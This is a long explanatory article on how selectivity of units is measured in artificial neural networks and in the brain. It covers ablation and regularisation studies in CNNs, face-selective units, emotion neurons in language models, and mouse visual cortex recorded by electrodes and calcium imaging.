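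The level of selectivity also changes during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked the index in ResNet-50, a convolutional network with four groups of layers, as it learned ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). The average index rose sharply in every group during the first pass through the training images. In the first three groups, it then fell quickly over the next three to five passes and settled, but it stayed high in the last group.

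A count of detectors can change differently during training. Martin's review of earlier work cites a finding by Zhou, Bau and colleagues that the number of units above their IoU cut-off grows as a network trains. Their detectors respond to visual concepts such as grass, whereas the index concerns output classes, and early layers could plausibly become more selective for concepts while becoming less selective for classes. A partly trained network could therefore score higher or lower than a finished one, depending on the measure and the layer.

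## Do selective units matter? A dispute that turns on the measure

Researchers who find a selective unit usually want to know whether the network needs it. They test this by ablation, silencing the unit and measuring what the network then gets wrong. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity index predicts the damage poorly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the index predicts the damage to single classes fairly well. Both groups used the same index and silenced units by setting them to zero, but they measured different kinds of damage.

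### Damage averaged over all classes

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They silenced one unit at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. The loss for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still picks the correct class but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the loss can reveal damage that accuracy misses.

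On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, silencing highly selective units did no more damage than silencing unselective ones.

Depth alone could produce part of the negative correlation. The index rises with depth, and Morcos and colleagues found that silencing units in early layers does more damage, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. When they calculated the correlation for each layer separately, it was still negative in the early layers but absent in the later ones.

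They suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, partly because batch normalisation improves networks and lowers the index. The ablations don't show such harm. Silencing a harmful unit would lower the loss, but a negative correlation shows only that silencing more selective units tends to raise the loss less.

The amount of damage also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing channels at their mean activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

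### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues silenced units in AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet or on the 365 scene classes of Places. For each unit, they measured the drop in overall accuracy and the drop in each class. If all C classes have the same number of test images, then

overall drop = (sum of the class drops) / C

If a network went from recognising every image of one ImageNet class to recognising none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, because that class is one of 1,000. On Places, it would fall by 0.27 points.

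One unit in the conv5 layer of AlexNet responds to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. An overall drop of 0.2 points means that the classes together lost a net 73 points. These two classes account for 38, so the others must have lost a net total of about 35. (The published accuracies are rounded, so the 73-point total could be anywhere from 37 to 110.) Silencing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 0.14 points. It also lowered accuracy for the fountain and hot spring classes.

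The same calculation shows how far damage must spread on ImageNet. Suppose that silencing a unit lowers accuracy by 0.2 points overall and by 41 points in the worst-hit class. With 1,000 classes, that class accounts for only 0.041 points of the overall drop. The class drops must add up to 200 points, and none exceeds 41, so at least five classes must have lost accuracy. A unit that responds to a part shared by many objects could affect several classes in this way. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that responds to wheels and most affects classes in which wheels are an important part.

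For more than half of the units in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Silencing units with a higher selectivity index reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Both comparisons used the same units, ablations and index, and differed only in whether they measured the drop in accuracy overall or for the worst-hit class.

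The drop in the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 numbers, so chance inflates it. If an ablation turned a random 2 percent of the images from right to wrong and another 2 percent from wrong to right, overall accuracy would not change. But with 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 4 points. On ImageNet, with 50 images per class, it would lose about 10. Drops of 23 or 50 points are far larger than chance would produce in this way, but a drop of 10 points on ImageNet could easily be chance.

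As a control, Zhou and colleagues replaced a layer's units with the same number of random combinations of those units and silenced one combination at a time. This damaged the worst-hit class less than silencing single units did, so the class-specific damage is not just a side effect of disturbing the layer.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class each unit would affect most. They fitted a classifier to the conv5 units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. Using the units' class selectivity, the classifier named the right class for 38.1 percent of units, compared with 0.3 percent for a random guess among 365 classes. The relation between selectivity and the most affected class carried over to new networks of the same design, although the prediction was wrong for most units. Matching units to visual concepts gave 38.7 percent,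 which they describe as better, but the difference is three of the 512 test units.

Their reply explains the ImageNet result better than the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. Those datasets have only ten classes, so a class that failed completely would noticeably lower overall accuracy, by up to 10 points. Redundancy is a likelier explanation for those results, because silencing one unit does little if several carry the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that different units represent some features redundantly. Even after losing about 80 percent of the filters in its most important layers, the network could recover to within 4 points of its original performance.

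Silencing several units at once partly overcomes this redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy for a given scene class, accuracy for that class fell by about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. If they chose the units and measured the damage on the same images, the drops are somewhat overstated, but chance could hardly explain so large a gap.

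### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on, but not whether it had to become selective in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing selectivity during training. They added a term, called a regulariser, to the loss that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss − α × (mean index)

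A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They calculated the mean index by averaging over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that the deeper layers, which have more units, would not dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

They trained 20 networks at each setting. The table gives the mean index without the regulariser, the lower mean with it, and the regulariser's effect on test accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

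| Network and data | Ordinary index | Lowered index | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

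In ResNet18, accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent at α = −1. Every α from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy, so the gain does not depend on a particular value. The two CIFAR-10 networks did not show this gain, and the result there is only that most of the selectivity was unnecessary.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. At an α of 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent. In ResNet20, the regulariser also produced many dead units, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with a version of ReLU that prevents units from dying, and accuracy still fell.

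Adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the index, so a network could lower it just by raising its units' biases. Precision is a good check for this because adding a constant doesn't change which images activate the unit most.

Leavitt and Morcos measured precision over each unit's top 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and top 50 for Tiny ImageNet, matching the number of images per class. Precision fell along with the index in both ResNets, so a constant shift cannot explain the results. When they rewarded selectivity instead, precision rose consistently in ResNet18 but not at large values of α in ResNet20. They suspect that some units in that case had become nearly silent. A unit that responds to only ten cat images has an index of 1, but its precision over 1,000 images is about 0.11, because the other 990 images in its top 1,000 are all tied at zero activation.

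Selectivity could also have moved from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity index. These combinations also became less selective under the regulariser, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective. In those two layers, the network may therefore have spread its class information over several units instead of losing it.

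### Rare units and a low mean

These experiments controlled the mean index, which can hide a few very selective units. But since the index cannot be negative, the mean does set a limit on how many there are:

share of units above c ≤ mean / c

With a mean of 0.12, up to 24 percent of the units could still score above 0.5, assuming layers of equal size. With a mean of 0.01, at most 2 percent could. The ResNet20 result is therefore much better evidence about rare units than the ResNet18 result.

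The regulariser also penalises each unit only slightly. In a network with 20 layers of 500 units and an α of −1, a unit with an index of 1 adds 1 / 10,000, or 0.0001, to the total loss. If the unit helps with only one of 200 classes, it offsets this penalty by lowering the loss on that class by 0.02, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.51. Training could therefore remove most selectivity and still leave the few selective units whose benefit outweighs the penalty.

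The accuracies are also averages over all classes, so the objection that Zhou and colleagues raised about ablation applies here. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 2 points overall could mean 2 points in every class or 20 points in one. The experiments show that these networks can classify well with a much lower average index, but some classes may still depend on selective units.

### The first pass through the training images

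Why do networks learn selectivity if they can do without most of it? Ranadive and colleagues looked for an answer in early training, when the selectivity index of their ResNet-50 peaks. They silenced channels from most to least selective and compared the damage with that from silencing them in random order.

In the first three of the network's four groups of layers, random ablation did more damage throughout training than silencing the most selective channels, but in the last group it did less. In the first and third groups, the damage from selective ablation was greatest in the early epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), while the damage from random ablation stayed about the same.

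They then applied the regulariser to the first three groups, with an α of −20. Networks regularised from the start were clearly less accurate than ordinary ones. Those regularised from the end of the first epoch, or from any of the next four, did almost as well as ordinary ones. Selectivity therefore seems to matter most in the first epoch, although rewarding it then did not improve accuracy.

Another explanation is that a regulariser this strong disrupts early training no matter what it penalises. An untrained network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. With an α of −20, lowering the mean index by 0.3 reduces the total loss by 6, nearly as much as learning to classify every image perfectly. The results at weaker settings fit either explanation, since an α of −1 made little difference even from the start and an α of −5 did some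 harm. Applying a penalty of the same size to an unrelated property of the units would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Selectivity combined with activity

The index also doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit with mean activations of 20 and 10 has the same index as one with 0.02 and 0.01, but silencing the first usually changes the next layer's input much more.

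In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined selectivity and average activation separately in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They defined selectivity as the difference between a unit's mean activation for one class and its mean activation for other classes. For each class and layer, they sorted units by both properties into a four-by-four grid with equal numbers in each cell, then silenced one cell at a time. They measured damage as the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

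In all four networks, silencing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage. In AlexNet, silencing it in the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, whereas "junco", a bird, fell by no more than 60 in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, silencing other cells also did considerable damage.

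This helps to explain the weak results for the index, which is roughly the ratio of the two quantities that Hayne and colleagues kept apart. Dividing the difference by the total removes the strength of the response. Average activation is also an imperfect guide to importance. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged. The unit would move to a more active cell, but silencing it would do the same damage as before.

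Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the class from the units in each cell. The probes did well both with units that strongly favoured the class and with units that favoured other classes over it. But silencing the units that favoured other classes did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. This suggests that researchers can read information from a group of units that the network may not use.

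### Sentiment in language models

The best-known case of this gap is a sentiment-selective neuron that Radford and colleagues reported in 2017, in an LSTM trained to predict text. Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it in 2019, and later papers summarise their result differently. Hayne and colleagues call the loss of performance negligible, Leavitt and Morcos call the effects equivocal, and Ranadive and colleagues call them mixed. None of these summaries suggests that the network depended on the neuron, but only the first implies that the network could do without it.

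Silencing more neurons does not always do more damage. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example from RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers used to classify emotions. For one sentence about a horror podcast, intervening on neuron 700 in layer 10 changed the sentiment the model assigned, but intervening on it together with two or three other neurons did not. This example proves little about the model in general, but it shows that intervening on a group of neurons can have a different effect from intervening on one of them.

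*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) silences between 2 and 128 of the top-ranked neurons in each layer. Silencing two or four neurons per layer sharply reduced the score for the emotion, and silencing more hardly changed it further. A researcher could therefore move the cut-off from 4 to 128 and report 32 times as many "emotion neurons" with almost the same effect. The score measures the model's internal activity along a direction associated with the emotion, so it does not show how much the text would change.

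An effect can carry over between models even if its location differs. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removes a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, that tracks how positive or negative a text is. This made sentiment harder to read out in three language models from the Llama and Qwen families, whereas removing a random direction did not. The best layer was different in each model and had to be found separately. The experiment removed a direction, so it did not test whether a cut-off for single neurons would carry over.

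### Measure, outcome and layer

Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used the same selectivity index, so the choice of measure does not explain their original dispute. The choice matters more when researchers ask what a unit is selective for. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found in 2018 that silencing units selective for edge orientation harms accuracy more than silencing less selective ones. Such units could serve many classes, so an index of class selectivity might give them low scores. Even with a measure made for the purpose, silencing a higher-scoring unit does not necessarily do more damage, as with the 33 letter units in the recurrent network.

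Whether selectivity helps can depend on which errors a researcher counts, even when the measure and the networks stay the same. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that lowering the selectivity index raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images by up to 4 points. But it also made the same kind of network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error.

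Layer and training stage also matter. Leavitt and Morcos found that penalising selectivity only in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and hardly changed ResNet20. Penalising it only in the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. This fits the ablations by Ranadive and colleagues, in which the most selective channels mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers. A study of late layers is therefore more likely to find that selective units matter than one that averages over the whole network.

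## Face-selective units: four criteria, four answers

Research on face perception uses a version of the class selectivity index, the face selectivity index (FSI), in which faces are always the favoured class. The usual cut-off is 1/3, which means the response to faces is twice the response to other images. Because the favoured class is fixed in advance, the FSI can be negative, unlike the class selectivity index, and a neuron that responds at random has an expected score near 0. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared the FSI with three other common criteria in a single network. The four criteria gave different counts of face-selective units, and which one gave the highest count depended on how a unit was defined.

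### One name, several formulas

In recordings from monkeys, researchers usually count only the response above the neuron's resting activity, as in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second at rest, 13 times for faces and 11 times for objects. The raw rates give an FSI of 2/24, or 0.08, while the increases of 3 and 1 give 0.50. If objects lowered the rate to 9, the formula would give 4/2, or 2, which is above the maximum of 1, so the researchers set such scores to 1. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* applies the same rule to artificial units and uses the response to a blank image as the resting level. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* uses absolute values in the denominator instead. Its "other" images are only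 bodies and fruits.

Some papers use the name for a different quantity. The "face-selectivity index" in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) is d-prime. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses both formulas under separate names. If class A is faces, the invented unit from the first section would have a "face selectivity index" of 0.82 in one paper and 0.42 in the other.

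### Single positions and whole kernels

Lado and Dobs used a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces and categorise objects. They showed it a localiser, a standard set of pictures that brain-imaging researchers use to find areas that respond more strongly to one category, such as faces, bodies or scenes, than to others. They examined five of the network's 13 convolutional layers.

They scored each layer in two ways. In this section, "unit" means a single position in a channel's grid of activations, and "kernel" means the whole channel, which most of the studies so far treated as one unit. For each criterion, the table shows the largest share of units that passed in any layer.

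| Criterion | Cut-off | Share of single units |
|---|---|---|
| Face selectivity index | above 0.3 | up to 20% |
| D-prime | above 0.65 | at most 3% |
| Rank-sum test, faces against all other classes | p < 0.001 | at most 3% |
| T-tests, faces against each other category | corrected p < 0.05 | at most 3% |

(Lado and Dobs describe an FSI of 0.3 as twice the response, but it is 1.86 times.)

Among kernels, more passed the d-prime cut-off than any other, up to 35 percent. Pooling can have this effect even if the underlying responses stay the same. Suppose that a unit gives 1 for 5 percent of face images, 1 for 2 percent of other images, and 0 for the rest. Its FSI is 0.03/0.07, or 0.43, so it passes that criterion. Its d-prime is only 0.16, because its responses vary widely between images. If 196 such units, arranged in a 14-by-14 grid, are averaged, the means don't change, so the FSI stays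 at 0.43. But if the units vary independently, the spread of the average is 14 times smaller and d-prime rises to 2.3. The rise in a real network would be smaller, because neighbouring positions see overlapping parts of the image.

The share of selective kernels also depends on how researchers reduce the grid to one number. Lado and Dobs tried the mean, the maximum and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Suppose a kernel gives 1 at all 196 positions for an image without a face, and a face raises five of them to 10. The face then raises the mean from 1 to about 1.23, the L2 norm from 14 to about 26.3, and the maximum from 1 to 10.

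| Pooling | Face | Other image | FSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.23 | 1 | 0.10 |
| L2 norm | 26.3 | 14 | 0.305 |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | 0.82 |

The kernel fails the FSI criterion with the mean, barely passes with the L2 norm and passes easily with the maximum. In VGG-16, too, the mean consistently gave the fewest selective kernels, as one would expect if many kernels respond strongly to faces in only a few places. A weak preference spread over the whole grid would favour the mean instead.

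Only the FSI showed a clear increase in face selectivity with depth. In Martin's networks, average class selectivity rose with depth on all four measures. The difference could come from using shares instead of averages, or from using faces instead of the network's output classes.

Criteria that select different numbers of units can still select similar kinds of unit. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, selected units in an AlexNet once with t-tests and once with a rule that the response to the favoured category had to be at least twice the response to each of the others. The rule was stricter than the t-tests in some layers and more lenient in others, yet the two sets of units had very similar average responses to new images. The choice of criterion may therefore matter little for studies that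 average over the selected units, but it still matters for studies that report how many there are.

### Do the criteria find the kernels that matter?

Lado and Dobs compared each criterion's ranking of the kernels in the last convolutional layer with a ranking based on ablation. The FSI's ranking came closest, with a rank correlation of −0.29. They treat this as agreement, so the minus sign probably comes from giving the top kernel rank 1, which pairs a high score with a low rank number. Even so, one ranking accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other. The other three criteria ranked the kernels similarly to one another but differently from both the FSI and the ablations.

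Kernels can have a large effect as a group even when the correlation across single kernels is weak. When Prince and colleagues silenced all the units selective for one category at once, different categories of unit affected the recognition of different objects. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the damage from silencing face units had a correlation of −0.21 with the damage from silencing scene units.

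Lado and Dobs also tested whether the selected kernels could be used to tell people apart. They took 96 kernels per criterion, the smallest number that any criterion had found, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people, using ten images of each. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four criteria. Each criterion may therefore find useful kernels, but the abstract gives no result for 96 kernels chosen at random from the layer's 512. If random kernels did as well, the result would not be evidence about selectivity. Telling people apart is also a different ability from telling faces from objects. A kernel that responded identically to every face and never to objects would have an FSI of 1 but carry no information about identity.

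They also compared a trained network with the same network before training. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the criteria agreed more in the trained network, and agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. The choice of criterion should therefore matter most for claims about untrained networks. This evidence comes from a short conference abstract on one architecture and one category. The network was also trained to recognise faces, so the percentages may be quite different in a network trained only on objects.

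### Face units in untrained networks

Baek and colleagues reported that face-selective units arise without any training. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to every other category, with p < 0.001 on a rank-sum test for each comparison. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58 percent) met this criterion. An earlier abstract from the same group, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), had reported such units in an AlexNet with shuffled weights, using 15 non-face categories for comparison.

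Chance variation between images can't explain even a share as small as 0.58 percent. If every unit responded to faces exactly as it did to the other categories, about 22 units would pass a single comparison in the right direction, and fewer would pass all five. The units must be responding to something that differs between these sets of pictures, though it is harder to establish that they are responding to the face.

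Baek and colleagues had good reasons to think so. They had matched the categories for luminance, contrast, size and position, and the units responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones. The units also responded more to four sets of new faces than to non-face images. But the new sets contained only faces, so the non-face images were apparently the original ones. The test therefore shows that the preference extends to new faces, but it doesn't show whether the units would also prefer faces to new objects.

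Later studies changed the images in every category. Prince and colleagues found that 14.6 percent of the units in layer fc6 of an untrained AlexNet were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7 percent after training. The untrained share is far larger than 0.58 percent, but it covers four categories and comes from a different layer and a different test. The untrained units did not keep their preferences with a second set of images. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, got the same result with an untrained ResNet-50, in which units that preferred faces or scenes in one set of images did not reliably do so in two others.

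Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested 20 untrained networks of four designs with a stricter cut-off. A face unit had to respond more to faces than to every other category, with a t-value above 7 for each comparison. They report that no untrained network met this criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. In their methods section, they say only that several networks had no such units, so some may have had units for one or two of the categories. With a cut-off of t above 3, some units qualified, but their preferences did not carry over consistently to new images.

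These cut-offs are easier to compare as d-primes. With 288 images per category, a t of 7 requires a d-prime of 0.58, and a t of 3 requires 0.25. The test Baek and colleagues used, with 200 images, requires about 0.34 if the responses follow a bell curve. Their criterion therefore lies between the two, and the disagreement about whether untrained networks contain face units is partly about where to put the cut-off. The failure on new images is the stronger objection, because it doesn't depend on a particular cut-off. The three failures are not fully independent, though, because Janini and Cichy took one of their test sets from Prince and colleagues, and the set Dipani and Ratan Murty used also has 80 images per category and may be the same one.

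Baek and colleagues also showed that a classifier could detect faces from the untrained face units almost as well as from the whole layer. But it could also do so from units selective for other categories, so detecting faces from a group of units is weak evidence that those units are specialised for faces.

When they compared untrained networks with networks trained on ImageNet plus face images, the trained networks had fewer face units (3,585, down from 4,267), but the average d-prime of those units was higher. They suggest that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and removes the weakly tuned ones. Removing the weak units would be enough to raise the average, because it includes only units that pass the test. If three units score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the weakest drops out, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.7 although the other two have not changed. Plotting the scores of all 43,264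 units before and after training would show whether any were sharpened. Face detection did improve with this training, which gives their explanation some support.

### Thirty-five networks and the human brain

Units in trained networks pass these tests, but that alone does not make them similar to face-selective areas in the brain. A unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything, but slightly more to faces, can both pass a significance test. In their Vision Sciences Society abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) therefore compared responses to individual images. They used one human localiser to select units in 35 trained networks, then compared the units' responses to 515 photographs with brain scans of eight people who had seen the same photographs.

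No network matched the brain as well as people matched one another. Across nine brain areas, the median correlation was 0.71 between one person's responses and another's, and 0.56 between networks and people. A second comparison, of which pairs of photographs produced similar patterns of activity, gave correlations of 0.47 between people and 0.21 between networks and people.

The longer paper corrects for noise in the scans by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two systems' reliabilities. After this correction, the correlation between different people's responses in the fusiform face area, the best-known face-selective region, was 0.98. The correlation for the network that matched the brain best overall was 0.32 lower. One difference was that the networks' face units distinguished human faces from animal faces more sharply than the brain area did.

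Dipani and Ratan Murty checked whether their own choices could explain the gap. They varied the cut-off from t = 3 to t = 11 for both the networks and the brains, and the gap remained at every combination. They also replaced the localiser with frames from colour videos. The new localiser picked out a very different set of units in the same networks, but those units still matched the brain much less closely than people's brains matched one another.

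Janini and Cichy reached a more favourable conclusion about the match. They scanned 32 people and tested eight ResNet-50 networks, trained without labels, on 40 kinds of image, such as round objects, cartoon faces and empty rooms. The mean correlation between the average response of the networks' face units and that of the fusiform face area was 0.73. For scene units and the brain's scene area, it was 0.93. Without images of the preferred category, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83.

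Much of the disagreement may come from what each study averaged. Janini and Cichy compared the mean response to each kind of image, which removes differences between images of the same kind. Dipani and Ratan Murty kept those differences. A face unit could match the brain's average response to cartoon faces but respond most strongly to different cartoons than the brain does. It would do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. The studies also used different networks and photographs. Scoring the same networks on the same images, once by kind of image and once image by image, would separate these explanations.

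## Mouse visual cortex recorded in two ways

A researcher can read the activation of an artificial unit exactly, but has to infer the activity of a living neuron from an electrical or optical signal. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging and electrophysiology* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch et al., 2021) compares electrode recording and calcium imaging, the two most common ways of recording many single neurons at once. A larger share of neurons responded to the stimuli in the electrode recordings, but the neurons that responded in the calcium-imaging recordings were more selective.

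### What each method records

Electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send as output. Each contact on a probe detects spikes from several nearby neurons, so a program sorts the spikes by shape and assigns each group to one neuron. The program can miss a neuron that rarely fires, because it has too few spikes to sort, and it can treat two neighbouring neurons as one. A neuron's response to a stimulus is the number of spikes it fires while the stimulus is on the screen.

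Calcium imaging detects the calcium that enters a neuron when it fires. The mice carry a gene for GCaMP6f, a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and a microscope films the glow. This method can find neurons that rarely fire, but it misses many spikes. In neurons recorded both ways at once, about 75 percent of the 100-millisecond intervals with spikes had no detectable calcium event. A rapid burst of spikes produces a disproportionately large event. A neuron's response is the summed size of its events during the stimulus.

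Both data sets came from the Allen Institute, which used the same stimuli and nearly identical equipment and training for each. Siegle and colleagues kept only the probably excitatory neurons in five visual areas. This left 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice and 11,030 electrode-recorded neurons from 52 other mice. The mice were awake and saw moving stripes (drifting gratings), still stripes (static gratings), photographs and film clips.

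### Which neurons counted as responsive

A neuron's preferred condition, such as stripes moving in a certain direction at a certain speed, was the one with the highest mean response. A trial counted as a significant response if the neuron was more active than in 95 percent of equally long intervals with a grey screen. The neuron was "responsive" if it responded significantly in at least 25 percent of the trials of its preferred condition.

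This cut-off is much easier to pass by chance for some stimuli than for others. Each of the 40 drifting gratings appeared 15 times, so a neuron needed four significant trials with the same grating to pass. If a neuron's activity were unrelated to the gratings and it had a 5 percent chance of a significant response on each trial, it would have about a 20 percent chance of reaching four for at least one grating. For the 120 static gratings, each shown about 50 times, the chance of passing is less than one in 1,000. The rule was the same for both recording methods, so it does not by itself explain the gap between them.

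A reviewer called the 25 percent cut-off "seemingly arbitrary". Siegle and colleagues replied that they had chosen it after looking at many neurons' responses, and showed that the electrode recordings had the higher proportion of responsive neurons at every cut-off except the very lowest.

The gap is clearest in an analysis that grouped neurons by how reliably they responded to the four kinds of stimulus. At the 25 percent cut-off, about 40 percent of the electrode-recorded neurons belonged to groups that responded to all four, and every neuron belonged to a group that responded to at least one. Only about 10 percent of the imaged neurons responded to all four, and the largest group responded to none. When Siegle and colleagues raised the cut-off for the electrode data to 40 percent, the two sets of groups became very similar. A reviewer doubted that the groups were real, but the example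 still shows how much a cut-off can change how responsive a brain area appears.

Siegle and colleagues measured selectivity by lifetime sparseness, which is higher when a neuron responds less evenly across conditions. They calculated it only for responsive neurons, so the two findings are not independent. A method that detects fewer responsive neurons also averages selectivity over a different group.

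### Comparing whole distributions

To avoid depending on the 25 percent cut-off, Siegle and colleagues compared the full distribution of response reliability, the share of preferred trials with a significant response. They did the same for lifetime sparseness. In both cases, they divided the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two methods:

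D = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ))

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of imaged and electrode-recorded neurons in bin i, and mᵢ is their average. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

If every imaged neuron had a reliability of 24 percent and every electrode-recorded neuron one of 26 percent, the share of responsive neurons would be 0 percent for imaging and 100 percent for electrodes. The Jensen–Shannon distance would be 0, because both values fall in the same bin. But with reliabilities of 29 and 31 percent, the distance would be 1, because the edge of a bin also acts as a cut-off. Bin edges matter less in real data, where the scores are spread over many bins. The distance also has no sign, so a reader needs the plots or the averages to see which method gives higher scores.

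The average distance across the five areas was 0.41 for selectivity to drifting gratings. If every neuron had either high or low selectivity, a split of 74 percent high with one method and 26 percent high with the other would give the same distance.

### Closing the gap step by step

Siegle and colleagues first tested whether differences between the experiments explained the mismatch. The electrode data had more neurons from layer 5 of the cortex and the imaging data more from layer 4, but matching the layers changed the results very little. The mice also ran more during the electrode sessions. Running slightly lowered responsiveness and slightly raised selectivity with either method, but matching the amount of running had a negligible effect. The glowing protein did not explain the mismatch either. In electrode recordings from mice that carried it, the share of responsive neurons was no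 lower than in ordinary mice, and selectivity was largely unchanged.

The choice of program for detecting calcium events had a much larger effect. One reviewer objected that the original program discards small events by design, which is bound to make neurons look more selective, so Siegle and colleagues tried a second program that keeps them. The two predicted true firing rates about equally well, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.50, but the second detected false events in 21 percent of 100-millisecond intervals, against 8 percent for the first.

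With the second program, imaged neurons were less selective than electrode-recorded ones, reversing the original finding. In one neuron, an index of orientation selectivity fell from 0.91 to 0.45. False events are always positive, so they don't cancel out over many trials and raise the response to every condition. Removing events smaller than three to four times the noise level brought selectivity closest to the electrode data, but responsiveness matched them only when nearly all events were kept.

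Siegle and colleagues then converted the electrode data into simulated imaging data. Their model takes the times of a neuron's spikes and calculates how much calcium would bind to the protein, how quickly the glow would rise and fade, and how much noise the microscope would add. They fitted some of its settings to neurons recorded both ways at once and the rest to the imaging data. They ran the simulated glow through the original event-detection program in the same way as the real glow. Converting glow to spikes is much less certain because imaging blurs the spikes' timing.

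After the conversion, nearly all neurons were more selective, and the average distance for drifting gratings fell from 0.41 to 0.14. In the same two-category terms, 0.14 corresponds to 58 percent against 42. Random subsamples of the imaging data differed from each other by 0.064 on average, so that is about the lowest distance one could expect. None of 1,000 such comparisons reached 0.14, so the remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

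The conversion did not close the gap in responsiveness, because the roughly 8 percent of neurons that switched between responsive and unresponsive did so in about equal numbers each way. Siegle and colleagues then looked at which neurons each method had recorded. The number of neurons per probe implied a density of about 42,000 per cubic millimetre, less than half the known density of about 90,000, so the electrodes had probably missed many quiet neurons. To imitate this bias, they kept only the most active imaged neurons. Responsiveness matched best when they kept 39 percent of the neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 7 to 34 percent in the other areas. But the most active neurons were also more selective, so this step widened the gap in selectivity.

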